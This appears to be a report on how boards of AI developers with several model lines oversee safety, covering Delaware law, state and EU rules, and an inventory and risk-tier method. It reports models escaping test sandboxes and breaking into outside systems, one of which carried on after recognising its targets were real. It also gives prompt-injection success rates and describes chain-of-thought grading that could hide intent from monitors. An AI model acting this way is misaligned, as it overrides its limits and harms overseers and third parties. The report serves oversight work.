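# Board structure and safety oversight at AI companies with several model lines

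## What a board does, and what several model lines change

A board of directors holds final authority over a corporation. It hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and watches how the executives run the company. Most directors do not work there day to day. At a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), the board also oversees the safety of the models, including which ones the company trains, which it releases and to whom, and how it responds when a test finds something dangerous. The large developers now build many models at once, some for the public and some only for their own researchers, and a board may be unable to keep track of them all.

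### Boards, managers and committees

Each US state writes its own company law, and many large companies, including Anthropic, have chosen Delaware's. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board either manages the business itself or directs the people who do. Every other state has an equivalent rule, according to OpenCasebook, a collection of legal teaching texts. Boards of large companies direct the business and leave the daily work to management, which consists of officers such as the chief executive and the managers below them. Shareholders own the stock but have no right to run the business. An executive at an AI company who decides to release a model is therefore using power that the board delegated and can take back.

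Directors act as a group. In Delaware, a decision normally needs a majority of the directors at a meeting, and the meeting only counts if a majority of all directors attend. A worried director can ask questions but cannot stop a release alone. The board can act between meetings only if every director agrees in writing.

A board committee consists of one or more directors who do part of the board's work. Delaware law lets a board give a committee nearly all of its powers, except changing the bylaws (the company's internal rules) and deciding most matters that the law reserves for a shareholder vote. Neither exception covers stopping a model release, so when a board sets up a safety committee, it can give the committee full power to block a release or only the right to read reports about it. OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety committees. Anthropic's had two members in October 2026, according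 to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026): Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

By default, shareholders elect the directors and can remove them by majority vote. A company's charter can change this by giving one class of stock the right to fill particular seats. Anthropic uses this option. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, describes a trust that elects a majority of the board and has no financial stake in the company.

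### What a vote can settle

A board vote determines what managers may do and who is responsible for it. If the directors decide that a model can't be released until an outside team has tested it, an executive who releases it anyway has defied the company's highest authority and can lose her job. Courts rarely reopen board decisions. *The Delaware Way*, an official State of Delaware guide, explains that judges defer to the business judgment of directors who act loyally and carefully, but that directors also have a separate duty of oversight, which requires them to set up reporting on the company's central risks and act on its warnings. The Delaware Code also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's staff and from experts the company chose with reasonable care.

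That protection covers the directors but does not make the reports more accurate. A director who approves a release relies on a description of the model that someone else wrote, so if the staff have missed something, the directors will miss it too. A vote also cannot make a safety filter work or show what a model will do in a situation that nobody tested.

Timing also limits a board's oversight, because companies often use a model themselves, in research, testing or training, before they release it or without ever releasing it. This is called internal deployment. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, available to its own staff on February 24, 2026, according to its safety documentation (quoted in joanv, *joanv's Shortform*). The company published that documentation on April 7 (hugobowne, *Overview*). A board that voted only on publication would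 have voted six weeks after staff got access to the model.

The pace may also increase. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that AI systems could take over all AI research in several months to several years, though he called this forecast extremely uncertain. If the shorter estimate is right, a great deal could change between two quarterly board meetings.

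### Model lines and what they share

A model line is a series of models, or of products built on them, that a company develops and releases on its own schedule. Anthropic also uses the term, and its *Models overview*, a guide for software developers, lists four current lines: Fable for the hardest work, Opus for long coding and office tasks, Sonnet as a faster middle option, and Haiku for simple jobs in bulk. Prices per million input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) range from $8 for Fable to as little as $0.10 for Haiku.

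OpenAI has a similar range. *Using GPT-6* presents Astra as OpenAI's most intelligent model and Sol as nearly as good at a lower cost, and there are cheaper versions below them. OpenAI also has separate lines for cybersecurity, images, voice and transcription, as well as a coding agent, Codex. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs, instead of only answering. Google has long split its Gemini models into a stronger Pro line and a cheaper Flash line, with image and video generators beside them, and Meta published its Llama models in several sizes. Google and Meta also run very large advertising businesses, so their directors have more to attend to besides AI safety.

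These lines share components, sometimes including the base model, even though they look separate to a customer. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*. Anthropic offered Fable to everyone and restricted access to Mythos. A layer of classifiers, programs that flag requests on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, made Fable fit for general use. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable could refuse a flagged request or pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Fable's safety therefore depended partly on a model from another line.

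Companies also reuse safeguards and test results across model lines. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the same protections against chemical and biological misuse that it built for an earlier model, Opus 5. Companies also update products together. OpenAI, for example, updated the software around Codex when it launched Astra. Outsiders can see less of how the lines share staff, but they probably do share some, because Anthropic puts each new model through one company-wide evaluation process, and specialists in fields such as biological weapons are hard to hire for each line separately.

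### Four difficulties

Directors cannot read everything about every model a company releases. Endoflife.date, a volunteer-run site that tracks software life cycles, lists 38 models that OpenAI added to its developer service on 24 separate dates between January and November 2026. That is more than three models a month, and the list excludes previews and models available only through ChatGPT. Many of these releases were surely routine, and a small transcription model hardly needs a board vote, but someone has to decide which releases are routine.

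The documents are also long. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, is 244 pages long. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published two months later, is 319 pages, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Directors who read them do so alongside other work. Narasimhan was running Novartis when Anthropic announced that its trust had appointed him, and he still was when he sat on the safety committee.

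One way to cut the load is to study the strongest model closely and reason downward from it. Anthropic does this. It found that Opus 5.5 did not reach its higher danger thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, and it concluded that Sonnet 5.5, which is less capable on most tests, did not reach them either. For that kind of risk the reasoning is sound, provided the weaker model really is weaker at the thing in question. (Haiku 5.5 beat two stronger Claude models on one part of a biology test, although it struggled to put the result to use.)

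This reasoning fails for other risks. A prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. In tests without Anthropic's extra protections, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5. The figure for Haiku was 24.4% when it operated a computer through its screen. Anthropic recommends Haiku for browser use, so this weakness matters in practice. A board that received reports only on the flagship model would not learn about it.

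Shared components also allow one mistake to affect several model lines at once. The clearest case involves the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Safety staff read it for signs of bad intent. If the company also grades it during training, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless, and staff lose that warning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Mythos Preview's chains of thought to grading. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. Until someone did, no report to a board on any of the three models could have mentioned it.

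OpenAI found the same kind of mistake in its own training, where it had affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, four generations of Instant models and two small models. The harm may well have been slight. OpenAI's analyses showed no clear loss in how well people could monitor the models, although the company could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, checked that work in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry that the mistake would otherwise have caused him. The case matters for a board because separate approvals for each model would not have caught a fault in the training process they all shared.

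Some risks fall outside every model line. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. The models ran with reduced safeguards and exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure. A manager in charge of Sol or Codex would have had little reason to keep track of a model that no customer would use, or to ask how well a test environment was isolated.

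Anthropic also has internal models of this sort. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI blogger thezvi, notes that the company's August 2026 risk report covers two of them, including one that Anthropic did not expect to deploy widely even among its own staff. The company's report also covers a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. If the board gets its information through the heads of product lines, models and cases like these can be left out of every report.

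Finally, the lines compete for safety staff and computing power, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5's abilities in chemistry and biology with automated tests only, and skipped those with human experts and participants, because the model was not at the frontier. That is a reasonable use of scarce expert time, but Anthropic is still choosing which line to test more thoroughly. Computing power is scarce too, and training runs, paying customers and safety tests can all draw on the same chips. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more.

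A line manager with a launch date has good reason to want the testers this week, and does not bear the consequences if another model is tested less thoroughly as a result. Someone with authority over all the lines has to decide which line gets the testers. That is usually the chief executive, who is also responsible for revenue and reports only to the board.

### Boards that make AI and boards that use it

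Most writing on boards and AI concerns companies that use AI tools rather than develop them. Lawyers and consultants write it for the directors of banks, retailers and manufacturers. In a typical memo from the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Recent Developments for Directors*, Thompson, Halverstam and Cooper report that nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have given AI oversight to a particular committee, and that nearly 75% of S&P 500 companies name AI as a material risk to their business. The risks they list include security holes, leaks of intellectual property and damage to reputation. Some of the advice, such as recruiting directors who understand the technology, also applies to AI developers. But a retailer can switch off an AI tool that causes problems or change supplier, while the developer's board has to decide whether the tool should exist in that form at all. Much of the harm from a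 wrong decision would fall on people outside the company.

There is little direct evidence on developers' boards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI developers and found board-level risk oversight at only three. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90% for this. Anthropic scored 25%, because its board approved policy changes and received reports but had no designated risk committee. In most cases the chief executive kept wide discretion over whether to release a model. The study separately scored whether a company had another oversight body outside its board, and only Anthropic clearly did. Google DeepMind scored 10% on this second measure, for mentioning "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without making clear whether they oversee or only advise.

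Those scores measure what companies had put in writing by late 2025. A board may do more or less than the policy states, and Anthropic has since set up its committee. The scores also treat each company as a whole, so they cannot show whether a board that oversees one flagship model well also keeps track of the small models, the coding agent and the internal-only research model. The best evidence on that so far comes from the companies' own documents, incidents such as the one at Hugging Face, and research on boards in older industries such as banking and aviation.

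## What law and public commitments already require of directors

Directors of a Delaware company owe a duty of oversight, which courts developed in cases about a health-care company, a bank, an ice cream maker and an aircraft manufacturer. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since written rules for AI developers, but these mostly concern the company's safety procedures and rarely mention its board. In September 2026, six companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for a board committee at each company.

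### How the courts built the duty

In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to give their company a reporting system that lets them see whether it is obeying the law. A 1963 Delaware decision had let directors wait until something made them suspicious. Allen was deciding whether to approve a settlement between shareholders and the directors of Caremark International, a health-care company. Caremark had pleaded guilty to mail fraud in 1995, after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients, and it paid about $250 million in fines and repayments. The shareholders had sued the directors for failing to prevent this. To decide whether the settlement was fair, Allen had to judge the strength of their claim, which he thought was weak. Lawyers still call suits of this kind Caremark claims.

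In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the idea that directors have a duty of oversight. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions by customers who were running a fraud. *AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026) summarizes the two ways the court said a board can breach this duty. It can fail completely to set up any reporting system or controls, or it can set them up and then consciously fail to monitor them. The court found neither failure at AmSouth, where compliance staff reported to the board, and dismissed the case even though those staff had missed the fraud.

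*Stone* also made good faith part of the duty of loyalty. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones or for acts in bad faith. A director who breaches the duty of oversight can therefore owe money personally. Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, so the company receives whatever they win. People injured by a product must bring their own claims.

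For years almost every Caremark claim failed, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made such claims more likely to succeed. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, a bacterium that killed three people. According to the shareholders' complaint, managers had seen repeated positive tests for listeria in the factories and the board had not heard about them. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report bad results. Blue Bell argued that it followed food safety regulations and that managers briefed the directors on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court said this did not amount to a system for the board itself to monitor food safety, and let the case go ahead.

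The Boeing decision of 2021 applied this reasoning to a much larger company. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program relying on one faulty sensor had pushed the plane's nose down. Judge Morgan Zurn found that the shareholders had plausibly alleged both kinds of breach. No board committee was responsible for airplane safety, and the audit committee concentrated on financial risk. The board did not set aside regular time for safety or require regular safety reports from managers, and it had no reliable way to learn of employees' safety complaints. The judge found that the board treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem when it should have investigated whether the plane was safe.

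Both rulings came before any trial. The judges assumed the shareholders' allegations were true and asked whether they would amount to a breach, so neither case established what the directors had actually done. Boeing's directors settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety experience and to create an ombudsperson role for certain employees' concerns.

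By then the board had already filled the most obvious gap by setting up a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, five months after the second crash. In January 2024, more than four years later, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because factory workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. The committee gave Boeing's board the structure that the judge had found missing, but it did not stop the company from delivering an unsafe aircraft.

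### From one product to many

The court in *Marchand* called food safety "mission critical" for Blue Bell partly because the company made only ice cream. If customers stopped trusting it, Blue Bell had nothing else to sell. A developer with a flagship model, several small models, a coding agent and an image generator could argue that no single line is mission critical. A flaw in a transcription model would hardly threaten OpenAI's survival. Alphabet, Google's parent company, would still have its advertising business if it withdrew Gemini.

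The Boeing case weakens this argument. Boeing sold several families of airliner as well as military aircraft, satellites and maintenance services, but Zurn still treated airplane safety as mission critical. She was concerned with a type of harm that any of Boeing's airliners could cause. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be something like a model helping a user build a biological weapon, or agents breaking into other companies' computers. The board's reporting system would have to cover every line where such harm could start, including models that only the company's own researchers use. It would also have to cover the test environments and safeguards the lines share.

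A court might not draw that inference from an aviation case. Bafus and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI oversight "may follow" the path of other technology risks, particularly where AI is core to the company. On that view, the argument is easy to make for Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell little besides AI. It is harder for Google and Meta, whose shareholders would have to show that AI safety was central to a business that still earns most of its money from advertising.

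Oversight claims against directors that survive in Delaware courts usually involve a broken law or a product that regulators already watch closely, such as food or aircraft. Judges have been much less willing to hold directors responsible for ordinary business losses, such as a bank's bad investments. Until recently, few laws dealt specifically with the dangerous capabilities of AI models, so a board's failure to monitor those capabilities would have looked more like a business mistake.

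In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers have a version of this duty too, and must watch for warning signs in the areas they run and report them upward. The head of a model line would presumably have to do this for that line. Shared classifiers and training systems may fall outside every line head's area, so someone else would have to report on them.

A more basic objection to relying on this duty is that directors breach it through bad faith, not poor judgment. Suppose a board receives a quarterly report on every model line, reads that a small model is easy to hijack, discusses it and approves the release anyway. If the model then causes serious harm, the directors have probably made a bad decision without breaching their duty of oversight. They would face much greater legal risk if they knew that no one reported to them on internal research models and chose not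 to change that.

Two cybersecurity cases show how much room the law leaves directors. In 2021 a court dismissed a claim against the directors of Marriott, the hotel company, over a data breach. Bafus and colleagues quote the court's remark that corporate governance "must evolve" to address cybersecurity risks. In 2022 another judge dismissed a claim against the board of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to get into US government agencies. Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity, but according to the complaint they had not reported to the full board about it for more than two years. The judge thought this was poor reporting but not bad faith.

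A board can therefore meet the legal standard with a system that does not work well. Nora Denzel, the lead independent director of the chip company AMD, calls this "vibe governance", according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*. She means that the company has a policy, a framework and some training, but no one asks who is responsible for the results or whether the controls work. The same article argues that boards which rush into AI fail the duty to monitor. That claim goes further than the case law, because courts usually defer to directors' business judgment, even on many hasty decisions, and a monitoring claim requires directors to have ignored warnings they knew about.

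AI developers now have such warnings. Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's directors can hardly claim not to know that the company's test environments might fail. If they did nothing and the same weakness caused another breach, shareholders would have a much stronger case against them.

All of this applies only to companies incorporated in Delaware. SpaceX, which merged with the AI developer xAI in 2026, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, so Delaware court decisions do not bind its directors. Directors of Delaware public benefit corporations, such as Anthropic, still have the duty of oversight, but they must also weigh a public purpose.

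### State laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and that, with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The central duty, in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (reproduced by Public.Law), is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework applies to the company's frontier models as a group, so this duty falls on the company.

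The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. One is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", which is the section's closest reference to a board. A company could satisfy this requirement with a committee of either directors or managers. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

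The framework also has to cover the review of tests and safeguards before the company decides "to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". At a company with several lines, this requirement can therefore apply to powerful models that no customer ever uses. The law separately requires the developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

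Other duties apply to individual models. A company must publish a report on each new frontier model, or "substantially modified" version of an old one, before or when it releases the model. A large developer must also include a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outsiders were involved. The company sets out in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. A model used only internally needs no such report, because AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party.

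SB 53's whistleblower rules require large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses a director or officer of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share that report with the person accused. The requirement is modest, but it gives directors a source of information that does not depend on the heads of the model lines.

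The law leaves gaps that the board of a company with several model lines should know about. A small model trained from scratch below the computing threshold is not a frontier model, even if the company also offers models that the law covers. If the company makes a small model by modifying a larger one, however, the computing power that went into the larger one counts toward the threshold. The threshold for catastrophic risk is also high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. A weakness that lets attackers hijack a cheap browser agent could do considerable harm without coming near either figure.

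The reporting rules have a similar limit. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the definitions involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, but it excludes behavior in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in may not qualify, so a board that heard only about incidents the company must report to the state might not have heard about it.

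California can impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025), these can apply to missing documents, false statements about risk and failure to follow the company's own framework. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The penalties are also small for companies that spend billions on computing power.

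SB 53's larger effect on directors may come through Delaware law. The statute requires a company to follow its own framework, so ignoring the framework can now break the law. Compliance with it is therefore the kind of matter on which Caremark requires a board to have reports. A developer that promised certain tests before release and skipped them for one model would have a legal problem as well as a safety problem, and a board with no way of finding out would be more exposed to liability than it was before 2026. Courts need not accept this argument, but it follows closely from older cases about obeying the law.

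New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's law, requiring a framework at the company level and reports on particular models. Developers have 72 hours to report incidents, less than under California's law, and repeated violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million. The act also leaves developers to design their own boards.

Illinois goes further, with SB 315 requiring developers to have safety audits from 2028. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts these audits with the plans and incident reports that other states require, and notes that California passed laws in October 2026 to set up a process for validating AI auditors. The audit rule does not specify how directors should organize themselves, but audits could still matter to them. If an auditor finds a serious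 problem and the board receives the report, the directors have a written warning that they will find hard to explain away later.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has such risk when its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. This is a tenth of California's threshold, so the Act may cover more of a company's smaller model lines. In July 2025, the EU published a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show how they meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter covers boards in more detail than any of the American statutes.

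Signatories to that chapter commit to defining who manages systemic risks "across all levels of the organisation". The code separates four jobs: overseeing the whole process, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and giving assurance that the process is adequate. A company can meet the commitment by assigning oversight to a committee of its supervisory board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. The executive who monitors risk should not also run the research or product work that creates it. Boards must also check whether the people responsible for safety have enough staff, money, information and computing power, which is directly relevant when model lines compete for testers and chips.

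These duties to organize responsibility fall on the company. The code also requires signatories to report on each covered model. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in another way. The European Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A CLS Blue Sky Blog post warns that directors face personal liability under the Act if their oversight is lacking, but the Act's fines for these models fall on the provider. A director might still face a claim under national company law.

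### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Some reports use its other title, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the text.

The accord calls for four layers of control at each company. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent board committee oversees the process, receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company addresses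 their findings.

This gives directors a clearer job than any of the state laws does. The commitment applies to the company, and its controls start during training, so a developer that follows it must include models before they are released. The wording also makes the committee responsible for whether problems get fixed. Boeing's board had no committee with that responsibility for airplane safety before the crashes.

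The accord is voluntary, though. Headlines called it "morally binding", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together at regular meetings. Those meetings carry some legal risk. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

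The standards could still gain some legal weight. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If the signatories agree on what a board safety committee should do, a large developer may have to explain in its California framework how it takes that into account. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which, according to Crowell & Moring, includes provisions for strong corporate governance and independent evaluation.

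Officials and companies spent the first two months mostly organizing. Trump announced a task force on October 4, and Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported in mid-October that it had formally adopted its charter. On December 3 its members met the signatories, with SpaceX now attending for xAI, and set the first deadlines. According to the White House's account in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They also "will aim to" have the independent board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance.

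Under those dates, a company that has no suitable committee yet could hire its auditor a month before the committee first meets. Managers would then probably choose the person who checks their work. OpenAI and Anthropic could avoid this by letting their existing safety committees choose the auditor.

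## Listing and ranking what the board has to oversee

At its first meeting, a safety committee needs a list of everything it oversees. The list needs to include research models, models still in training and the environments where staff test them, all of which a product catalog leaves out. The committee also needs a ranking, since directors can't study every release closely.

### Making the inventory

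The inventory should have an entry for every model that someone can run, including models that customers will never see. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections at each stage. The inventory should also list large training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

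Each entry names the person responsible for the model and the older model it came from, if any. It also records who can use the model, which systems it can reach, how long it can act before a person checks its work, and which safeguards are on. The safeguards can change often because researchers switch them off to measure what a model can do.

Each shared component needs its own entry listing the model lines that depend on it. If staff find a fault in a shared classifier, they can then see at once which lines it affects.

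The heads of the model lines can supply most of this information, and the company can check their answers against its own computing records. Anthropic's security plans from October 2024, listed on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), include using automated scans to inventory all its software. A similar scan for models would look for anything that uses a lot of computing power and isn't on the list.

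Larkfield, an invented company with four model lines and 22 releases a year, shows what the result might look like. A release here means giving a new or changed version to people who did not have it before, so Larkfield counts a new flagship model once when its staff get it and again when the public does.

| Model line | Where it comes from | Who uses it | Releases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Larkfield's base model | Staff first, then the public | 4 |
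| Small model | Distilled from the flagship | The public | 9 |
| Coding agent | The small model, with extra training | Customers, on their own computers | 7 |
| Research model | Larkfield's base model | Staff only | 2 |

Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. All four lines use the same test environment and monitoring system, and the three public lines share a set of classifiers. A flaw in the base model could reach every line.

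### What Anthropic found in July 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that three of its models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The company found six runs in which a model had gained access to real systems. The earliest incidents dated to April. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

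In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside firm, provided the test environment. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models also ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses for its public products. The models used simple, well-known methods, and in the most serious case reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

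The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized that they were real in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected it but convinced itself otherwise. The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, stopped once it concluded that it had reached a real company. Anthropic finds the newest model's behavior somewhat encouraging but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is the company's own judgment, and when it published, it was still discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models.

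A product catalog would have left out both the research model and the test environment, which all three incidents had in common. Listing the environment might not have prevented them, though, because both companies believed it was cut off from the internet and would have recorded it that way. The inventory should therefore also record who last tested each such claim, and when.

### What safety frameworks leave out

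Neither Anthropic's safety framework nor OpenAI's covers everything a board needs to know about, so listing only the models a framework covers would save work but leave the board with an incomplete list.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers every public model. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic decides it could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either because it might act against human intentions in an important setting or because it could automate research. Internal models that do large-scale research entirely on their own are always covered. The report can omit an internal model that is about as dangerous as a public one, even if the internal model runs with fewer safeguards.

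One of OpenAI's two frameworks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a danger threshold that the company's existing safeguards do not address. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, as well as agents used only inside the company if they substantially extend what AI can do. Distilled models and small updates count if their abilities increase unexpectedly. According to a footnote, a model derived from one below the "High" threshold will normally need no extra safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to think it has become significantly more capable.

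That makes sense for knowledge about weapons, since a small model seldom has more of it than the large model it imitates, but it makes less sense for weaknesses that get worse as models get smaller. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, for example, was easier to hijack than Opus 5.5, and a test for increased capability would not reveal such a weakness.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers released models, and "in some cases" internal ones, but only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's commitments to its charitable mission, calls it a watered-down version of the older framework. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, but the newer one is its official framework under California's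 law, so the older document's broader promises about internal models don't have the same legal backing.

At Larkfield, all three frameworks would cover the flagship. Anthropic's would also cover the small model and the coding agent, because both are public. OpenAI's older framework might not require a new assessment of either. It is unclear whether its newer one would cover the small model, because California's rule on modified models may not extend to distilled ones. Under all three, coverage of the research model would depend on the company's judgment. A board's inventory should include all four lines and note which framework, if any, applies to each.

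### Assigning risk tiers

OpenAI already ranks models by what they can do, using two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI's newer framework has three tiers. Its tiers for loss of control also depend on how independently a model can work, although OpenAI describes most of that part as exploratory.

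For a board, capability alone isn't enough. The Claude models in the July incidents used simple methods, so a ranking by capability might not have singled out those runs. The greater danger came from the open internet connection and the lack of live monitoring. Larkfield therefore considers three things when it assigns a tier:

- Capability, meaning the worst harm the model could help cause with its safeguards off. This sets the starting tier. If tests cannot rule out a higher tier, the model goes into the higher one.
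- Access, meaning both who can use the model and which systems the model can reach. Wide or poorly controlled access raises the tier by one.
- Autonomy, meaning how much the model does before a person checks it. Long unsupervised work also raises the tier by one.

A low score never lowers a model's tier. If Larkfield averaged the three scores, a very capable research model could end up in the middle tier just because few people use it.

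By these rules, the flagship and the research model start in the top tier, with six releases a year between them. The coding agent starts in the bottom tier but moves to the middle because it runs programs on customers' computers without asking first. Two of the small model's nine releases let it control a web browser, so those two also go in the middle tier. That puts nine releases in the middle tier and seven in the bottom tier.

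A shared component takes the highest tier of any line that depends on it. At Larkfield, the base model, the classifiers, the test environment and the monitoring system are all in the top tier. The 22 releases don't include changes to these components, so the committee will do more than six reviews a year.

The person who assigns the tiers should not run a model line, because a high tier can delay a launch. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, decides whether the *Preparedness Framework* covers a model when that is unclear.

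### Illustration 1: small risks over a year

Suppose that each of Larkfield's 22 releases has a 0.5% chance of causing a serious failure, and that a failure in one release does not make another more likely. The chance of at least one serious failure in a year is then:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^22 ≈ 0.104, or about 10%.

Over five years at the same pace, the chance of at least one failure is about 42%. The six top-tier releases alone would have about a 3% chance of at least one failure in a year. If every release were equally risky, a committee that looked only at the top tier would miss most of the risk. Tiers help only if they put the riskiest releases at the top. If the other 16 releases were each a tenth as risky, the yearly chance would fall to about 4%, and the top tier would account for roughly four-fifths of the expected failures.

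The 0.5% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With a 0.1% chance per release, the yearly figure is about 2%, and with 1% it is about 20%. The calculation does not measure how bad a failure would be, and it leaves out failures during training and testing, which is when the July incidents happened.

### Illustration 2: safeguards that fail together

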